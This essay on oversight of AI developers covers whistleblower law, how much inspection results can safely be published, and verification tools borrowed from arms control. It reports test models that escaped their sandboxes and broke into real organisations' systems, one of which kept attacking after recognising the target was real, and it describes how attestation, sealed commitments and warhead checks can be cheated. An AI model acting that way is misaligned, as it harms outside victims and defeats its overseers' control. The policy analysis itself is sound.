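An employee may know about the 3,000 accounts long before any auditor does, and commercial secrecy need not stop her from reporting them to the authorities. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has protected people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law. Any new category of protected AI information would need a similar exception. Without one, she might commit a crime by reporting the accounts.

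California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

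These rules are fairly strong if the case reaches court. Once the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The judge can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether her treatment would frighten other employees.

Whether she is protected could depend on how the company worded its safety framework. If it had promised to limit access to people who need it, the 3,000 accounts would break that promise, and therefore the law. If it had promised only "appropriate" security, she might have to argue that the accounts created a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The definition includes risks from how a developer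 stores a model, but an engineer who spots a faulty setting is poorly placed to judge what a thief might do with the weights.

The section's list of people she may tell also leaves out journalists and outside auditors. This omission matters given the dispute over whether OpenAI dismissed researchers for how they spoke to evaluators. An employee in another job, such as payroll, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected violations to government agencies.

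New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general law. The EU's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on their report.

Nuclear workers have had federal protection against retaliation since 1978. The NRC can fine a plant owner that punishes an employee for raising a safety concern, or suspend its licence. SB 53 gives no regulator the job of defending a dismissed AI engineer, so she would normally have to sue her former employer herself.

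## What can the public be told?

A regulator with good reason to withhold its inspectors' findings still has to publish something, or the public must take the company's word. It could publish something such as a total across companies, a verdict or a redacted report, and some of these would help an attacker more than others. The NRC relies heavily on totals. They would work badly for AI developers, because there are too few companies for a total to conceal any one company's results, and because a count of passes means little to readers who don't know how hard the test was.

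### Seven formats

Suppose a regulator inspected Company A, the developer that let 3,000 employees copy its weights although only 40 needed to, and four of its rivals. The regulator found nothing seriously wrong with the rivals.

| Format | What the public might read | What an attacker learns | What a citizen can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals across companies | "One of five developers failed" | That one of the five is an easy target | That the problem exists, but not where |
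| Pass or fail for each company | "Company A failed" | Which company to try first, if the fault is still open | Which company to distrust, if the test was a fair one |
| Grade | "Company A: 2 out of 5" | Roughly how weak the company is | How it compares with its rivals and with last year |
| Signed auditor's statement | "From January to June, Company A did not limit access to those who needed it" | The kind of weakness | Who vouches for the verdict, and what they examined |
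| Redacted report | The auditors' account with the number of employees blacked out | Whatever the redactor overlooked | How the auditors worked and how much they held back |
| Full release after a delay | "Until March, 3,000 employees could copy the weights" | Little, if no other company has the same fault | Whether the original verdict was fair |
| Public report with a classified annex | "Company A failed. Details are in the annex" | Nothing beyond the public part, unless the annex leaks | That some officials can read the details |

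A grade can hide a serious fault, even though it looks more informative than a pass or fail. Suppose inspectors score ten areas of security from zero to five and publish the average. A company could get full marks in nine areas and zero for controlling access to the weights, and its grade would still be 4.5. The regulator could prevent this by capping the overall grade at the score for the most important controls.

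An auditor's statement can mislead the public if it leaves out the limits of the audit. METR and Redwood's investigators covered 18 days of events at OpenAI, from 26 June to 13 July, although the company acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The investigators were open about their limits, but OpenAI could truthfully have announced that "independent experts investigated the incident", and most readers would have assumed that they had looked at everything. A signed statement should therefore give the period covered, the kinds of evidence examined and anything the company refused to show. It shouldn't list the systems the auditors examined, because an attacker could work out which ones they had skipped.

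Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is a fairly good example of partial disclosure, although the company was reporting on itself. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which its model Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Knowing the size of the review lets readers tell whether the fault was rare or common. Anthropic promised to release one lightly redacted transcript within a week and the others, withheld to protect the affected organisations, once it could. It was also discussing an outside review with METR. Readers need such a review because they can't check Anthropic's count themselves.

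Redaction can also leak information. If the auditors black out the number in "3,000 employees", the width of the gap may show that it has four digits.

Releasing the full inspection file after a delay comes too late to protect anyone from the original fault, but an inspector who knows that outsiders will read it in two years has a reason to write a fair summary now. The regulator has to set the release date in advance, because the company could otherwise keep finding reasons to postpone it. AI developers could probably accept shorter delays than nuclear plant operators because their systems change faster.

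In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese AI models. The committees had received classified briefings, and the report's contents page lists a classified annex. Readers learn that secret evidence exists but can't tell whether it strengthens the public findings. A public report with a classified annex works best when people who disagree with the main conclusions can read the annex and are allowed to say publicly whether the summary is fair. The minority party can do this in Congress, but an AI regulator would need an equivalent, such as an inspector general.

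### How hard was the test?

All these formats depend on the test behind them, and an easy test can make a whole industry look secure. Suppose half of all developers are careful about security and half are careless. On an easy test, 95 per cent of the careful developers and 80 per cent of the careless ones pass. On a hard test, 50 per cent of the careful developers and 5 per cent of the careless ones pass.

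| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 87.5% | 27.5% |
| Chance that a company is careful, before the test | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a company is careful, once it has passed | 54% | 91% |

An easy test makes the industry look better, but passing it is almost no evidence of good security. Passing a hard test is strong evidence, even if the industry's overall results look very bad. Readers would also need to know how hard the mock attacks on nuclear plants were to interpret their results, but the NRC keeps even the written procedure for the exercises secret.

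A regulator could publish a good deal about a test's difficulty without describing the attack. It could use a public scale such as RAND's to name the class of attacker that the testers imitated. It could also give the size of the team, the number of weeks they had, and whether they started with an employee's laptop or with nothing. An attacker who read this would learn how much effort the test involved but not which routes the testers tried. If the regulator published the description before any company took the test, people would have less reason to suspect that the test had been made easier for a favoured company.

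Those facts measure effort, and a large team can still be incompetent. To measure skill, the regulator could build a dummy system, plant 20 known faults in it, and ask the testers to attack it before they visit any company. If the regulator reported that they found 14, the public would learn that they miss roughly three faults in ten. Publishing the score would not expose any company's weaknesses, because the faults would be the regulator's own. The dummy would have to resemble a real developer's systems, though, and testers who knew they were being scored might try harder than usual.

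To interpret a rise in the pass rate, readers also need to know whether the test has changed. A regulator could tell them by publishing only a label: "harder than last year", "easier" or "about the same". The NRC could do this now without revealing the size of its mock attacking force. Outsiders would have to trust the label, so a few cleared reviewers from outside the agency should sign it, and the regulator should publish any dissent.

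### One failure among five

Suppose the regulator announces that one of five developers failed but doesn't name it. With no other information, a reader should give each company a one-in-five chance of having failed. If the four that passed then tell their customers, anyone who hears from all four can identify the fifth.

| Companies that have announced a pass | Companies still silent | Chance that any one silent company failed |
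|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20% |
| 1 | 4 | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 33% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 100% |

This assumes that the announcements are true and that readers had no reason to suspect one company more than another. Each announcement increases suspicion of the companies that haven't spoken, which gives those that passed a stronger reason to speak. The public could learn which company failed within an afternoon. A company that passed but never comments on security would share the suspicion with the one that failed.

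The regulator could forbid companies to announce their results, but a customer with a large contract would still ask for them. In the United States, a company would probably challenge a ban on truthful statements about itself as a violation of free speech.

A company's silence can be evidence that it failed, even when nobody publishes a total, and that evidence is stronger when more companies publish good results. Suppose that each company has a 20 per cent chance of failing, and that three in four of those that pass announce it. A silent company then has a 50 per cent chance of having failed. If only one in four of those that pass announce it, the chance is 25 per cent, slightly above the original 20.

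Nuclear plants are harder to single out because there are more of them. If one of the 95 reactors in the NRC's oversight programme failed a test, the chance that it was any particular reactor would be about 1 per cent. That chance would reach one in two only after operators had announced passes for 93 of the reactors. In practice the group is smaller, because the NRC held mock attacks at only 17 power plants in 2025. For a reader who knew which 17, the chance that a particular plant had an ineffective exercise would be 6 per cent if both ineffective exercises happened at one plant, or 12 per cent if they happened at two.

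The NRC's totals give its two fuel factories much less anonymity. Its report on 2025 lists three access-control violations at these factories, so a reader knows that they occurred at the plant in Virginia, the one in Tennessee, or both. A reader can also work out that the factory tested in a mock attack that year didn't lose, because every lost exercise led to a Green finding, a grade that the NRC gives only to power plants. These inferences don't reveal a weakness, but they show how much a careful reader can learn from anonymous figures when the group is small.

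Naming the companies would be more honest than publishing anonymous totals. A total would still lead to the exposure of the company that failed, but the regulator would not control when, and innocent companies would be under suspicion until then. The total might even be more dangerous than a named verdict. If the regulator published "one of five failed" while the 3,000 accounts were still open, rivals could expose Company A within days, before it had closed them. The regulator should hold back both the total and the name until the company has repaired the fault or a fixed deadline has passed.

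It should also publish all five verdicts on the same day. If it published passes immediately but held back failures until the companies had made repairs, readers could infer a failure from a missing verdict. No timetable can wholly prevent this, because a company that hadn't finished its repairs by the common date would still stand out.

There are two serious objections to naming companies. A company that expects public embarrassment may fight its inspectors over every document, and a regulator that knows a bad verdict could cost a company billions may hesitate to give one. Anonymous totals could ease both pressures, but with five companies they probably wouldn't stay anonymous. It would be better to reward cooperation in other ways, such as lower fines for faults that a company finds and reports itself.

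### California's anonymous summary

California will soon test anonymized reporting on AI developers. SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to send the legislature and governor a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed (text of the law on CounselStack). The office must leave out anything that would compromise public safety, national security, or a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. Readers won't learn which models the incidents involved (CalMatters, 2025).

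The state has scheduled the first report for 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* on its official tracker, California Agency Reports. In August 2026, neither the tracker nor Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* page listed a filing.

The first report may contain very little, because a developer has to give only the date of an incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Few incidents qualify. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said there that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Mission Local reported both remarks.

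If the report gives a total of zero, readers won't know whether there were no incidents or whether incidents went unnoticed, went unreported, or fell outside the definition. A total of one could reveal too much, because readers would connect it with whatever had been in the news. The state could make a zero more useful by requiring every large developer to sign a yearly statement that it knows of no reportable incident, so a company that had kept quiet about one would have to lie.

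Officials will see more than the public. Large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, by default every three months. They submit it through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The yearly incident report doesn't have to cover these summaries. The office may also pass individual incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after considering the risks to secrecy. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish yearly summaries of whistleblowers' reports, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips. Those may tell the public more than the yearly incident report, because employees can report concerns before anyone is hurt.

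### Four developers and one contractor

In the summer of 2026, four developers each had to decide what to tell the public about similar mishaps. They had all hired Irregular, an Israeli start-up, to test how well their models could hack. In its exercises, a model had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The models weren't supposed to have internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them, and some broke into real organisations. Nobody stole any weights, but a developer whose weights had been stolen would also have to decide whether to tell the public.

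| Developer | When it learned of the breaches | When the public learned | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July, from its own review | 30 July | Its own announcement |
| OpenAI | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | Its own announcement |
| Meta | Late July, according to Irregular | By 6 August | Confirmed after a press report |
| Google | Late July, according to Irregular | 18 September | Confirmed after a press report |

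*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the developers in late July. Anthropic, however, says it found its three incidents first and told Irregular on 27 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that Irregular had also mentioned related incidents at other companies. Some people in the industry therefore knew by the end of July that the problem affected more than one company, but the public took seven weeks to learn this.

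Google's model had broken into three companies' systems in May. In one case it guessed passwords, and in two it used credentials it had found in public online repositories, according to Sabin (2026), *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google told the affected companies but thought the breaches didn't warrant public disclosure because they had caused no harm. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* adds that Google notified the authorities. These are respectable reasons, but Google was judging its own conduct, and the victims of such breaches may be unable to correct it. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed the break-ins.

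In early August a journalist asked Irregular whether other clients were affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that they couldn't "go into further details", according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. On 6 August Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, joked that Google's Gemini needed to catch up on accidentally attacking other companies. Gemini had already done so in May. Anyone who suspected Google in August was right, but had no better evidence against Google than against any other developer that had kept quiet.

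Separate announcements also obscured the cause. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) argued that the cases looked like three stories about rogue AI when they were one story about a shared supplier. The distinction matters for the remedy, because four developers losing control of their models would call for different rules from one contractor leaving a network open. (The first explanation isn't entirely wrong, since by Anthropic's account one of its models kept attacking after it had recognised that its target was real.)

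### What a reporting duty would have changed

No American law required any of these disclosures. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, explains that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. Three of the four kinds require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless the developer was running a test designed to provoke the deception. Models that attacked strangers because they mistook the situation for an exercise don't fit any of the four.

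European law may reach further. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered that incident but may not cover future ones.

Suppose California had kept its 15-day deadline but required a report whenever a developer's model gained unauthorised access to an outsider's system, whether or not anyone was hurt. Anthropic's report would have been due on 8 August, OpenAI's on 13 August, and Google's and Meta's no later than 15 August. The state would have had all four reports almost five weeks before Google's public confirmation. An official comparing them would have seen the same contractor, Irregular, in each, and would have had more authority than a journalist to ask it for a list of its other clients.

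The duty wouldn't have uncovered the breaches any sooner. The earliest dated from April, and a deadline that runs from discovery doesn't make a company look for breaches. The public wouldn't have learned much either, since the reports are confidential and citizens would have had to wait for the anonymous summary in January.

Confidential reporting could have made things worse if it had replaced public disclosure. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI publicly disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. If OpenAI had told only a state office, Anthropic might not have searched its records that week. A duty to report should therefore require the company to publish a short notice, with its name and the kind of failure, as soon as publication no longer endangers the victims.

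Arnold and Llerena want states to require reports of model theft and loss of control even when nobody has been harmed, with a brief notice first and the details later. They would let companies anonymise and combine their reports so that no company suffers for looking for problems. They are right to worry that companies will be discouraged from looking, since Anthropic attracted bad press by searching 141,006 runs. But anonymity wouldn't have lasted in August, when reporters had already named three of the four companies. A promise not to fine companies that report promptly would protect them better.

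In August, a month after the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, according to Fortune (2026). The company had opposed the law's stricter predecessor, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

Requiring the testing contractor, Irregular, to disclose would have been simpler than requiring each of its four clients to do so. The UK AI Security Institute, a public body, detected on 28 July that models it was testing had gone out of bounds, and it published an account by 4 August. Irregular had no comparable obligation. If it had been required to name every affected client once the victims were safe, the public could have learned about all four developers on the same day.

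## Can security be proved by technical means without being shown?

Technical means can prove some narrow claims about security without revealing the details. Readers of a verdict on a company's security normally have to trust the people who saw the evidence. With the right tools, an outsider could check which software a computer loaded, or whether a document has changed, without seeing the secret itself. Arms control experts have worked on a similar problem for decades, because a country that agrees to dismantle warheads doesn't want foreign inspectors to learn how to build them.

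### Covered screens and coloured lights

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't secretly use civilian nuclear programmes to make weapons. In 1997 it adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gives its inspectors wider rights of entry. According to IAEA (2026), 144 states had a version in force at the end of 2025. Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already visiting the site.

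A state can ask for managed access, which limits what inspectors see, to protect commercial secrets, a site's physical security or information that would help someone build a weapon. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002), a State Department analysis, lists measures that the IAEA accepted for American sites. Staff may clear away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain areas.

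Under the model text, managed access must not stop inspectors from doing what is needed to give credible assurance that the state is hiding nothing. The same rule would suit an AI developer. Staff could cover the names on the list of people who can copy the model weights while an inspector counts the entries, but they couldn't refuse to produce the list.

The United States also kept the right to exclude inspectors wherever it alone decides that they would gain access to activities of direct national security significance. This did little harm to the IAEA's work, since the United States already had nuclear weapons and had no duty to accept inspections. But if an AI law gave developers a similar right, inspection would be effectively voluntary.

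Covering things up works only if the inspector can do the job without the secret. To confirm that an object is a warhead, an inspector needs measurements of its insides, and those are secret. One answer is an information barrier, a machine that takes the secret measurement and displays only the result. Hoibraten (2011) describes two prototypes that Britain and Norway built to a joint design, each with a gamma-ray detector and a control unit. The unit showed a green light if fissile material was present and a red one if it wasn't. (In the exercise, radioactive cobalt stood in for the fissile material.)

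But both sides have to trust the machine. The host country must be sure that the machine doesn't leak the measurement, and the inspector must be sure that nobody has rigged the light. The host usually keeps the machine before the inspection and so has a chance to tamper with it. The host can also plan around a simple test. If the light turns green for anything above a certain mass of plutonium, the host knows how much it can remove and still pass.

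### How to compare two warheads without looking

In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret at all, and they published the method in *Nature* in 2014. A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is that a warhead matches a reference warhead the inspector already accepts as real.

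The host fires neutrons through each warhead at a row of detectors, which are small containers in which passing neutrons leave bubbles. The warhead blocks some of the neutrons, so the pattern of bubbles behind it would reveal its design. Suppose that a detector would collect 1,000 bubbles with nothing in the way, and that the real warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 300 at one spot. The inspection then goes as follows:

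1. The host, alone, preloads that detector with the missing 700 bubbles and does the same at every other spot. It prepares one set of detectors for each warhead.
2. The inspector chooses at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the one under test.
3. The host fires the neutrons, while both sides monitor the strength of the beam.
4. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the warheads match, every detector has about 1,000, because 700 plus 300 is 1,000.

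The inspector learns nothing about the design because he knew before the test that an honest host would produce a count of 1,000 everywhere. The counts vary by chance, typically by about 32 either way, but this variation carries no information about the warhead.

Suppose the warhead under test is a fake that adds 500 bubbles at that spot. The host could preload one set with 500 instead of 700, so the fake also reaches 1,000. But the inspector might put that set behind the real warhead, where the total would be 800, and the other behind the fake, where it would be 1,200. The host can't know the inspector's choice in advance, so it has a one in two chance of being caught in each round. Its chance of getting through five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

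*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) reports a test of the idea that used no plutonium, only patterns of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a hood. A matching pattern produced the expected flat result, and the detectors clearly exposed three altered patterns. A fourth, with one steel cube swapped for aluminium, was borderline, since a matching pattern would produce a deviation that large about 1.3 per cent of the time.

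A panel of American weapons laboratory experts reviewed the proposal in 2014. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, liked the inspector's late choice but found two weaknesses. If a test goes wrong, for example because the beam stops early, the detectors reveal part of the preloaded pattern and so part of the secret. The method also proves only that the objects are the same, so unless someone has established by other means that the reference is a warhead, all of them could be empty containers. Glaser and colleagues suggest taking the reference from a deployed missile, which makes a fake less likely but still relies on people to track the reference from the missile to the test.

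### What a chip can vouch for

AI developers could use similar digital methods. In remote attestation, a chip signs a report on the software it is running. In a sealed commitment, a company publishes a fingerprint of a document and can reveal the document later. Computers can also carry out zero-knowledge proofs about data instead of warheads.

| Method | What it proves | To whom | What they must still trust |
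|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attestation | That a genuine chip loaded a particular piece of software | Anyone who can check the chip maker's signature and knows which software to expect | The chip maker, the chip's resistance to tampering, and whoever reviewed the software |
| Sealed commitment | That a document is the same one the company fingerprinted earlier | Whoever reads the opened document | Whoever recorded the date |
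| Zero-knowledge proof | That a statement about some fingerprinted data is true | Anyone, without seeing the data | Whoever collected the data |

Remote attestation depends on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into the chip. When the machine starts, it computes a fingerprint of the software it loads. An outsider sends the machine a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number and the fingerprint together, which prevents the company from replaying an old report. The outsider compares the fingerprint with that of the software inspectors have approved.

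Suppose a developer keeps its weights on a server whose software releases a copy only after two people approve. Inspectors could read that software once, and a regulator could then check remotely every hour that the server was still running it. This would help because verdicts go out of date quickly, and the continuous monitoring in AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits would need tools of this kind. The developer could also encrypt the weights and release the decryption key only to machines with an approved report, so a thief who copied the encrypted file would gain little.

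*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, June 2026) describes a trial in which the Brussels think tank Pour Demain examined the inner workings of GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, inside protected hardware. Pour Demain worked with Tinfoil, a company that sells this kind of hosting and employs both McCann-Sayles and Verma. The aim is for the auditor to get the results without the weights, and for both sides to get proof of what ran. The protection made the work 33 to 38 per cent slower, compared with about 5 to 7 per cent normally, because the tool for examining the model forced far more traffic between processors, and the hardware encrypts all of it.

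That is acceptable for an occasional audit. But GLM-5.1's weights were already public, so the trial put no secret at risk. The trial also protected the weights from an auditor, whereas a regulator would worry about thieves and the developer itself.

A developer that wanted to cheat would have the chips in its own building, much as the host country has the warhead detectors. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, the protection in today's chips is unlikely to withstand every state's capabilities. Experts disagreed widely about whether hardware could ever support checks between rival states. Optimists thought production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought it was impossible. Checking a company is easier than checking a hostile government, but security at SL5, the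 top of RAND's scale, has to protect against theft by a hostile government.

### The plan and the fingerprint

A sealed commitment is much simpler and needs no special chips. Suppose a developer finishes its security plan on 1 March, and the plan promises to close contractors' accounts on the day they leave. The company adds a long random string to the file and computes a hash of the result, a 64-character code like those inspectors could keep for sealed files. It sends the hash to a regulator, which publishes it with the date.

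Suppose a company publishes a hash computed from its security plan and a secret random string. In June somebody steals the company's model weights, using the account of a contractor who left in April. The plan says contractors' accounts are closed "on the day they leave", and the company now has a strong reason to change that to "within 90 days". An investigator asks for the plan and the random string and computes the hash again. If the company has changed the plan, the result will not match the published hash, because it is practically impossible to write a different plan that produces the same one.

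The random string stops a spy from guessing what the document says. Without it, if the document were a single sentence stating how many employees can copy the weights, a spy could compute the fingerprint for every number up to 10,000 in less than a second and see which one matched. With the string added, there are far too many possibilities to try.

Under a badly designed scheme, a dishonest company could still register both a strict plan and a lax one, then open whichever suited it after the theft. To prevent this, the regulator should accept only one plan at a time, with each new version replacing the last, and the investigator should be able to open every version. The investigator could then also see whether the company had weakened its plan shortly before the theft. If companies filed only when a plan changed, however, an attacker might infer from a new fingerprint that something had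 gone wrong. Companies could avoid this by filing every month with a fresh random string, so that even an unchanged plan got a new fingerprint.

The company could also claim to have lost the plan, so a heavy penalty for losing sealed evidence should cover the plan too. If the company produces the plan, the investigator will know what it said in March, but will need to check the logs and question the staff to learn whether anyone followed it.

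### Proving a number without showing the names

A developer could go further with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim about a document is true without revealing the document. For example, it could publish a fingerprint of its access list and then prove that the list has no more than 40 names, without revealing any of them. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace the idea to the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s. Marleau and colleagues wrote in 2015 that even proving knowledge of a message with a given fingerprint could take hours or days of computing. The methods have become much faster since.

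The harder problem is that the company could have made up the list, since the proof shows only that the fingerprinted list has at most 40 names. The panel found the same problem with warheads, where a country could present identical empty containers. A server with remote attestation could reduce the problem by producing and signing the list itself. Outsiders would then have to trust the chip and the people who reviewed the server's software, but not the company's word about who was on the list.

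### Bribes, bugs and spare copies

Even sound proofs can't rule out a disloyal employee. If a spy bribes both of the people who must approve a copy, the approved software will release the weights as designed, and the chip will correctly report that the approved software is running. The software may also contain a flaw that its reviewers missed. Once somebody found the flaw, attestation would at least show which servers were still running the faulty version.

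The report also covers only the machines that the company has told the regulator about, so it can't rule out a second copy of the weights on another machine. A meter on the network cable could help a little. The UN board describes tamper-detecting devices that measure traffic and sign their own readings. Suppose the weights take up two terabytes and a meter on a research cluster's only outside connection shows 50 gigabytes leaving each month. At that rate, sending out the whole file would take at least 40 months, or ten if a thief compressed it to a quarter of its size. The method wouldn't work at a site that serves a popular chatbot, because the chatbot's ordinary answers could add up to more data than the file. A meter also wouldn't detect an employee carrying out a hard drive.

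*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, treats hidden activity as a separate problem from checking what a party declares. It covers agreements between states on training and using large models. That work takes thousands of chips for months, and so many chips need buildings and electricity that others can look for. A stolen or forgotten copy of a model's weights fits on a few drives, so it is much easier to hide.

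Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checking. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The taps and sensors could be fitted to existing chips, but they expect that cheats could get round all three layers until researchers make substantial progress. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. These could provide some assurance with little preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to the company. If only two administrators know about a spare copy of the weights and neither wants to talk, these checks could miss it too.
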